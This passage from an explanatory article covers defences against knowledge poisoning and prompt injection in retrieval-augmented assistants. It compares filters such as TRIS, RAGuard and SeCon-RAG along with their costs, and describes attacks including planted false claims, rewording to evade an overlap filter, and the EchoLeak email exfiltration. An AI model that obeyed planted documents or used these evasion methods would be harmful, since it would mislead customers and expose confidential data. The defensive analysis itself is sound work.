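| Reports from users | Buttons to report spam and to rescue good mail | Complaints about bad results | Ratings of answers, which rarely identify a bad document |
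| Operator | Often one provider for millions of people | One company for the whole engine | Each company, with its own settings |
| Mild response to a suspicious item | Spam folder | Lower ranking | Only if the builder adds quarantine or weights |

A filter's flags are more often right when attacks are common. If half of all incoming messages are spam, and a filter catches 90% of the spam while flagging 1.8% of good mail, about 98% of its flags are right. A mail provider can therefore act on most flags without asking anyone, and its users' corrections give it new examples for training the filter. CleanBase had nearly the same error rates on Natural Questions, but under 1% of its flags were right because malicious documents were so rare.

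A central operator can also respond faster. According to ACM Queue, one organisation controls a web search engine and can update it quickly, whereas enterprise search software runs at many organisations that often keep old versions. RAG builders who run their own pipelines are in the same position as those organisations. Amazon and Microsoft are closer to the web search operator because they host services for many customers. They could in principle use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others, although customers might object to a provider studying their private files.

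Web search engines can misjudge a page more safely because they can lower its rank without removing it, and people can still find it further down the results. Lowering a document's rank works less well in RAG. If the model receives five passages, a document that falls from third place to sixth has no more influence on that answer than a deleted one. A lower-ranked document can still reach the model, though, if no other document covers the same subject. If a dealer's page is the only one that covers an old filter housing, a weight of 0.7 would still leave it at the top for questions about that housing.

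### When leaving it out is reasonable

Suppose the filter company has a second assistant that only its engineers use. Its knowledge base holds 200 manuals that the engineers wrote and only two employees can change. The assistant can only answer questions with links to the manuals, so it can't send messages or issue refunds. An attacker would have to take over an employee's account to change a manual, and the engineers would probably recognise a wrong cartridge interval.

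A rough calculation shows why a filter might not be worthwhile there. If *p* is the chance that a malicious document arrives in a given year, the filter's expected annual benefit is

*p* × share caught × cost of the harm

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the filter catches 90% of malicious documents, and a successful attack would cost $20,000, the filter saves an expected $18 a year. Scanning 200 manuals costs almost nothing, but an engineer might spend two days a year installing and maintaining the filter, at $400 a day. With those figures, the filter pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 4.4% a year.

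The company would probably get more from spending the two days removing old manuals and checking the numbers in current ones. Outdated manuals and wrong numbers are more likely than injected instructions in a collection like this, and an injection detector wouldn't find them. A free malware scan that the company already runs would still be worth keeping.

The judgement changes if text from outsiders can get into the collection. An upload form or a crawler could easily push the chance of an attack above 4.4%. So could a connector to the support wiki, even though only employees can edit it, because support agents paste customers' claims there. More editors would also raise the chance, as would a collection too big for its owners to know well.

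The case for filtering is also stronger if a bad document could do more harm. If the assistant could issue refunds and a successful attack would cost $200,000, the filter would pay for itself even if the chance of such an attack were only 0.44% a year. Opening the assistant to customers would also increase the potential harm, since they are less likely than engineers to notice a wrong interval.

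## Where should checks sit, and which documents should they cover?

For most companies, checking each document once at indexing takes fewer resources than checking the retrieved passages for every question, and it doesn't delay answers. A check at retrieval is worth adding when the question helps expose a bad passage. Checks that take few resources should cover every document, and a company can keep the more intensive ones for documents that outsiders wrote or that the first checks flagged as suspicious.

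### Counting the checks

Suppose a check costs *u* per text wherever it runs. For a collection of *D* documents, checking at indexing costs

D × u

If customers ask *Q* questions and the retriever returns *k* passages for each, checking at retrieval costs

Q × k × u

The two costs are equal when Q = D / k. The unit cost cancels out, so a cheaper detector doesn't change the break-even point. If the filter company has 1,000 documents and retrieves five passages per question, checking at indexing becomes cheaper after 200 questions. At 1,000 questions a day, the company reaches that point in less than five hours.

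After the first load, the comparison is between the number of documents that arrive or change each day and the number of passages that customers' questions retrieve each day. For a large archive that few people consult, inspecting passages at retrieval can take fewer checks than inspecting documents before indexing. The table assumes five passages per question.

| | Filter company's assistant | Records archive |
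|---|---|---|
| Documents at the start | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| New or changed documents a day | 10 | 200 |
| Questions a day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Checks in the first year, at indexing | 4,650 | 1,073,000 |
| Checks in the first year, at retrieval | 1,825,000 | 36,500 |

At $0.0001 per check, roughly what Google's hosted filter charges for 1,000 tokens, the filter company would pay about 50 cents a year to check at indexing or $183 to check at retrieval. The archive would pay $107 at indexing or about $4 at retrieval. Passages are shorter than documents, so a provider that charges by length would bill less for the retrieval checks, but indexing would still be cheaper for the company and retrieval for the archive.

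The archive could also check a passage the first time a question retrieves it, then store the verdict and reuse it until the document changes. The many documents that nobody asks about would never be checked, and only the first person to retrieve a passage would wait for the check. This works only for checks whose results don't depend on the question.

*Scan or Index?* (2026) applies the same kind of arithmetic to searching books. The total cost after *N* questions is the cost of preparing a book plus *N* times the average cost of a question. By the sixth question about a book, embedding it in advance had become cheaper than having a model judge candidate passages each time. The study measured the cost of finding passages, not of security checks, but it shows that preparation can lower the total cost after only a few questions.

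The sums are small for both companies, so delay will often matter more than money. If a detector takes half a second per passage and checks five one after another, every customer waits an extra two and a half seconds.

### What the question reveals

Some checks can't run at indexing because they need the user's question. In Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues' *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small language model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately. A filter then measures how densely the passage repeats words from the question and from that answer. Planted passages tend to score high because they have to match the question and supply the attacker's answer in a short space.

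A source's interest in the answer also depends on what someone asks. A dealer's page is a good source for the dealer's opening hours but a poor one for which brand of cartridge to buy. Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore score each page in relation to each question. In their design, the system can pass the page, exclude it, send it for review, or keep it and tell the reader about the source's interest. A check at indexing would have to choose the same treatment of a page for all future questions. Zhou and Qian haven't yet tested whether their method improves answers.

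Retrieval also puts conflicting passages side by side, where a check can compare them. When a customer asks about cartridges, the system retrieves both the manual's figure of six months and the upload's figure of three years. A check at indexing could look for the same conflict, but it would have to predict which of a document's many claims will matter.

Mistakes at retrieval also do less damage. If a retrieval filter drops a harmless passage, only one answer loses it, but a document rejected at indexing is unavailable for every answer. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs, so that others can replace the ones its filter drops. Without an attack, the filter flagged 2.3% to 6.3% of harmless passages, but the system still answered at least 99.8% of the test questions correctly. At indexing, the same error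 rates would send 23,000 to 63,000 of every million harmless documents to a reviewer.

### Keeping private text out

Only a check before embedding can keep a customer's home address out of the index and its backups, and away from the provider if the company uses a hosted embedding model. A retrieval filter can stop the assistant from repeating the address, but it runs after those copies have been made.

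Companies often use data-loss prevention tools, which search files and network traffic for confidential text. These tools can't read embeddings, according to Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines*, which reports on the 2026 research project VectorSmuggle. A tool that can detect an address in a complaint can't detect it in the complaint's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Most indexes also store each chunk's text, so a company could scan that, but it would find the leak only after it had happened.

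Earlier checks can also examine the original file and wait for an engineer's opinion.

### TRIS

Munir and colleagues designed TRIS to filter retrieved passages before the model reads them. TRIS has a clustering step, an overlap filter and an optional consistency check.

The clustering step embeds the passages again with a different model, sorts them into three groups by similarity, and keeps the largest group. The overlap filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops any passage that matches too closely, because simple poisoned texts begin by repeating the question. For the consistency check, a language model answers the question from memory, then drops passages that strongly contradict its answer unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

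The researchers tested TRIS on their 50-passage version of the PoisonedRAG attack. They recommend using the clustering step and overlap filter by default. Together, these add about 12 milliseconds per question.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
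| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

On Natural Questions, the overlap filter alone achieved almost all of this, cutting attack success to 4%. But an attacker can evade the filter by rewording the opening of each planted text, which raised attack success to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA, compared with 45% and 77% with no defence. The filter might also drop a harmless FAQ page, since each entry begins with a question much like the customer's.

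The consistency check cut the reworded attack's success on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The system can skip the check unless the clustering step and the overlap filter disagree. They disagreed on 21% of HotpotQA questions, which reduces the average added delay to 3 to 4 seconds, although customers whose questions trigger the check still wait the full time.

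The consistency check would do little for the filter company. When Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events the model had never learned about, the check returned no judgement on any of them and kept every passage. It would do the same with passages about the cartridge's lifespan, which the model wouldn't know either. The two steps that take less compute don't depend on what the model knows, and they removed all 30 planted passages in that test.

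TRIS also needs a fairly large set of passages to compare. The attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time with only five passages per question, but 3% to 4% of the time with ten or more. A company that retrieves two or five passages would have to retrieve more to use this defence.

### RAGuard

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, test how much each passage affects the answer. (The statistical filter in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* has the same name but works differently.) They first train the retriever to rank poisoned texts lower. The language model then answers the question with all the retrieved passages, and again with each passage left out in turn. For passage *i*, the suspicion score is

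Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here *sᵢ* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, *ΔHᵢ* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and *λ* is 0.5. The system removes the passage with the highest score.

Suppose the assistant answers "three years" from five passages, but "six months" without the customer's notes. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the uncertainty falls by 0.3, the notes score 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. Leaving out any other passage barely changes the answer, so each of the others scores about 0.01. The system drops the notes and correctly answers "six months".

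No attack succeeded against RAGuard in the tests on Natural Questions. This is limited evidence, because the attacks succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time without a defence, and some tests had as few as 33 questions open to attack. Zero successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues used one random seed for each test and haven't tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG.

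The defence takes six model calls per question with five passages and eleven with ten, instead of one. The paper doesn't convert this into seconds, but if each call took two seconds and the system made them in sequence, the customer would wait 12 seconds instead of two for a question with five passages. A company that runs its own model can process the extra calls together, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that this reduces the wait to about the time of two calls.

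RAGuard may remove a harmless passage if it contains a fact that no other passage gives, because leaving that passage out changes the answer. RAGuard also fails when several planted passages agree. If five planted forum posts all say three years, removing one leaves four, and the answer stays the same.

CleanBase, which looks for groups of similar documents, has the opposite weakness. It can flag five matching posts before anyone asks a question, but it normally misses a document planted alone. Using CleanBase at indexing and RAGuard at retrieval could therefore catch more attacks than either alone. A pair of planted documents might still escape both, because CleanBase needs a group of three and when RAGuard removes one of the pair, the other stays in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested the combination.

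### A filter in each place

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested one filter before retrieval and another when someone asks a question. The first removes a document only if it is suspiciously close to the centre of a cluster and its content looks unlike a small set of verified documents. The second uses a language model to compare each passage with the question, the other passages and what the model learned in training.

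In the hardest setting on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with both filters, 25% without the early one, and 56% without the later one. The later filter, which saw the question, mattered more, but the early one still stopped many attacks that the later one would have missed. The result may depend on how cautious the early filter is, since it removes nothing unless both of its tests agree.

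SeCon-RAG took 1.21 to 1.45 minutes per batch in most of the timing tests. Si and colleagues describe it as only 10 seconds slower than TrustRAG in one of them, but their figures (1.06 and 0.67 minutes) differ by 23 seconds. Without the number of questions in a batch, these times don't show how long a single customer would wait.

### A staged design for the support assistant

The filter company could combine these ideas so that most documents get only a quick check:

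1. Record where each document came from, who wrote it and how it arrived, and store a fingerprint of the file.
2. Apply cheap rules to everything, such as a malware scan, removal of hidden text, detection of personal data and a fast injection detector.
3. Send documents from outsiders, and any that the cheap rules flag, to a costlier check that compares their claims with the manuals and asks a language model to look for instructions.
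4. Quarantine whatever that check can't clear until a person decides.

Recording origin matters most for documents that look normal. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested this on an assistant for UK building regulations. A filter withheld text chunks from any document that wasn't on a list of official documents and their fingerprints. The filter didn't judge whether a text was true, and it caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A check on the finished answers also stopped attacks, but mostly by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 74 percentage points.

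The origin filter's good result depended on the set-up. Accuracy fell by 32 points in a variant that handled other parts of the index differently. He recommends controlling which documents are admitted before they are indexed, and logging who admitted each one.

An approved list would suit the filter company's manuals, because its engineers know which ones are official. The list can't replace the other checks, since the company also wants information from customers and dealers, who will never be on it. The company should treat documents of unknown origin, and wiki passages that match a customer's ticket, as if they came from outsiders.

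The expected cost per document is

c₁ + p × c₂

where *c₁* is the cost of the cheap checks, *p* is the share of documents that go on to the costlier check, and *c₂* is the cost of that check, including any human review. Suppose a much larger company ingests 10,000 documents a day. Outsiders wrote 1,500 of them and the cheap rules flag another 500, so *p* is 20%. The cheap checks cost $0.0001 per document. A language-model judge costs $0.00033 and flags 3.5% of what it reads, and each review costs $1, so *c₂* is about $0.0353. The expected cost is

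$0.0001 + 0.20 × $0.0353 ≈ $0.0072

or about $72 a day, compared with $354 if every document went through both stages. The difference in workload may matter more. Reviewers would get about 70 documents a day instead of 350, and one person can clear 240.

The threshold for sending items for closer review has a large effect on *p*. In a simulated workload, Zhou and Qian sent on 26% of groups of related questions. A looser threshold raised this to 41%, and a stricter one lowered it to 17%. Because they sorted invented questions rather than real documents, a company can't assume that the same percentages would apply to it. If its *p* varied over the same range, its daily bill would be between about $60 and $145.

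Staging does let some attacks through, because a malicious document that seems trusted and passes the cheap rules never reaches the costlier check. The share of malicious documents caught at that stage is

share sent on × share caught by the costlier check

If 90% of harmful documents reach the judge and it catches 46% of those, as Fomin's best usable prompt did with injections, the stage catches 41% overall. Sending every document to the judge would raise this to 46% but cost five times as much. This company would probably do better to spend the money on a stronger judge for outsiders' documents than on sending every engineer's manual to a weak one.

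### Rescanning

The company should keep the original files and record in the index which version of each check a document passed, so that it can rescan documents when detectors improve. A better scanner for hidden text, for example, can't work from the extracted text alone.

The company doesn't need to rescan everything at once, and could start with documents from outsiders that the assistant has retrieved in the past month, because these are the most likely to be misleading somebody now. It should also try the new detector on a sample before letting it withdraw anything. A false alarm about an indexed manual would remove information that the assistant already uses, rather than just delay a new file.

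A retrieval filter can help choose which documents to rescan. If it keeps dropping passages from the same dealer's page, the pipeline could rescan the whole page with the more resource-intensive check and perhaps remove it from the index permanently.

### Holding or withdrawing

A company can hold a new document until the checks finish, or index it immediately and withdraw it if a check fails. Holding delays harmless documents, but indexing first exposes customers to malicious ones while the checks run.

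Without security checks, changes to documents can become searchable within seconds. In *PULSAR* (2026), a retrieval system for companies' visual documents, half of all changes became searchable within 2 seconds and 95% within 43 seconds. In its busiest hour, the slowest change took 328 seconds. The table is based on a two-second delay before a document is searchable, an automated check that begins on arrival and takes half a second, and a two-day wait for human review.

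| Document | Index first | Hold until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, passes the automated check | Searchable in 2 seconds | Searchable in 2 to 2.5 seconds |
| Harmless, but flagged for a person | Searchable in 2 seconds | Searchable after two days |
| Malicious, caught by the automated check | Almost no exposure | No exposure |
| Malicious, caught by a person | Exposed for two days | No exposure |
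| Malicious, missed by both | Exposed until someone notices | Exposed until someone notices |

A fast check can run while the pipeline embeds the document, so there is little reason to index it before the check finishes. The order matters for documents that wait for a person to review them.

Suppose a flagged document has a chance *m* of being malicious. If it is malicious, it misleads *r* customers a day and each wrong answer costs *h*. If it is harmless, having it in the index is worth *w* a day. Over a review of *t* days, indexing first has an expected cost of m × t × r × h, while holding costs (1 − m) × t × w. The time appears on both sides, so holding is the better choice whenever

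m × r × h > (1 − m) × w

With *m* at 0.9%, 20 affected customers a day and $5 per wrong answer, the left side is $0.90, so holding the document is better unless it is worth more than about $0.91 a day. A stranger's installation notes are probably worth less, but a dealer's copy of a recall notice could be worth far more, so a reviewer should see it at once. Faster review lowers the cost of both options but doesn't change which is better.

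When a document changes, the company can also keep the last approved version searchable while the new one waits for approval. If a dealer edits one line of a long page, customers miss only that edit in the meantime. This would be a mistake if the old version had become dangerous, for instance because it recommended a cartridge that has since been recalled.

### Finding and removing every copy

To withdraw a document, the company has to find everything the pipeline made from it. It needs a record that links each version of a file to its chunks, embeddings, keyword entries and summaries, and to any stored answers based on them.

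He's experiment shows how easily a copy can survive. It used LightRAG, which stores text chunks and also builds a graph with short descriptions of the things that documents mention and how they are related. These descriptions don't record which document they came from. When a genuine amendment to the regulations was left off the approved list, the filter withheld its chunks, but its wording still reached the model through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured. Poisoned text also reached the model through the graph.

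The leak also made the filter look harmless. Leaving out the genuine amendment caused no measurable loss of accuracy because the model still received its contents. A company that tested its filter only by counting correct answers could wrongly conclude that the filter removed documents completely without reducing accuracy.

In its discussion of stored memories, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists verifiable deletion as an open problem. It also recommends letting auditors see why a system stored an item and when that item will expire. A partial test of deletion is to ask the questions that used to retrieve a withdrawn document and search the resulting prompts for its wording. This can reveal a surviving copy but can't prove that none exists.

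The company should also log which chunks went into each answer. If 20 customers a day receive the three-year claim and a reviewer finds it after two days, the company can use the log to find the 40 people who need a correction. It can also check whether the assistant used the claim in answers on other subjects.

### Limiting who can retrieve a document

Some malicious documents will pass every check. A company can reduce the damage by limiting whose questions can retrieve an outsider's document. The filter company doesn't need one customer's installation notes to answer another customer, so it could make them available only to the person who uploaded them and the support agents working on that complaint.

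If 500 customers a month ask about cartridges, a false file could mislead all of them without the restriction, but only one customer and a few agents with it. An attacker who uploaded one would mostly affect the answers to their own questions. The company would lose some useful tips from customers, but an engineer could approve the best ones for everyone.

The system has to apply the restriction before the retriever chooses passages. If it retrieves five passages and then removes four that the customer may not see, the model has only one left. The permissions also have to cover summaries and other derived text, or the contents could leak as they did in He's graph. Crawled pages are harder to restrict because the company collects them to help everyone, so they warrant the more resource-intensive check and a visible label naming the source.

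Limiting a document to a few readers doesn't always make it safe. In the EchoLeak demonstration, the malicious email was in only one employee's mailbox, but Copilot could combine it with confidential files that employee was allowed to read. An agent's assistant at the filter company should therefore lose access to other customers' records, and to tools such as refunds, while an outsider's document is in its prompt.

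*Cordon-MAS* (2026) sets a similar limit inside the system by giving the model that writes the answer a list of checked claims instead of the documents. An instruction to recommend a repair firm should be hard to convert into this form because it isn't a factual claim. But "The cartridge lasts three years" would convert easily, so the design still depends on checking that claim against another source.

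There seem to be no published measurements of how much retrieval limits reduce harm in working RAG systems. The main advantage of these limits is that they don't depend on recognising the attack. If the filter company restricts every upload to its own case, a false document that no detector can identify still can't reach the other customers through the index, unless an agent copies it into the wiki.
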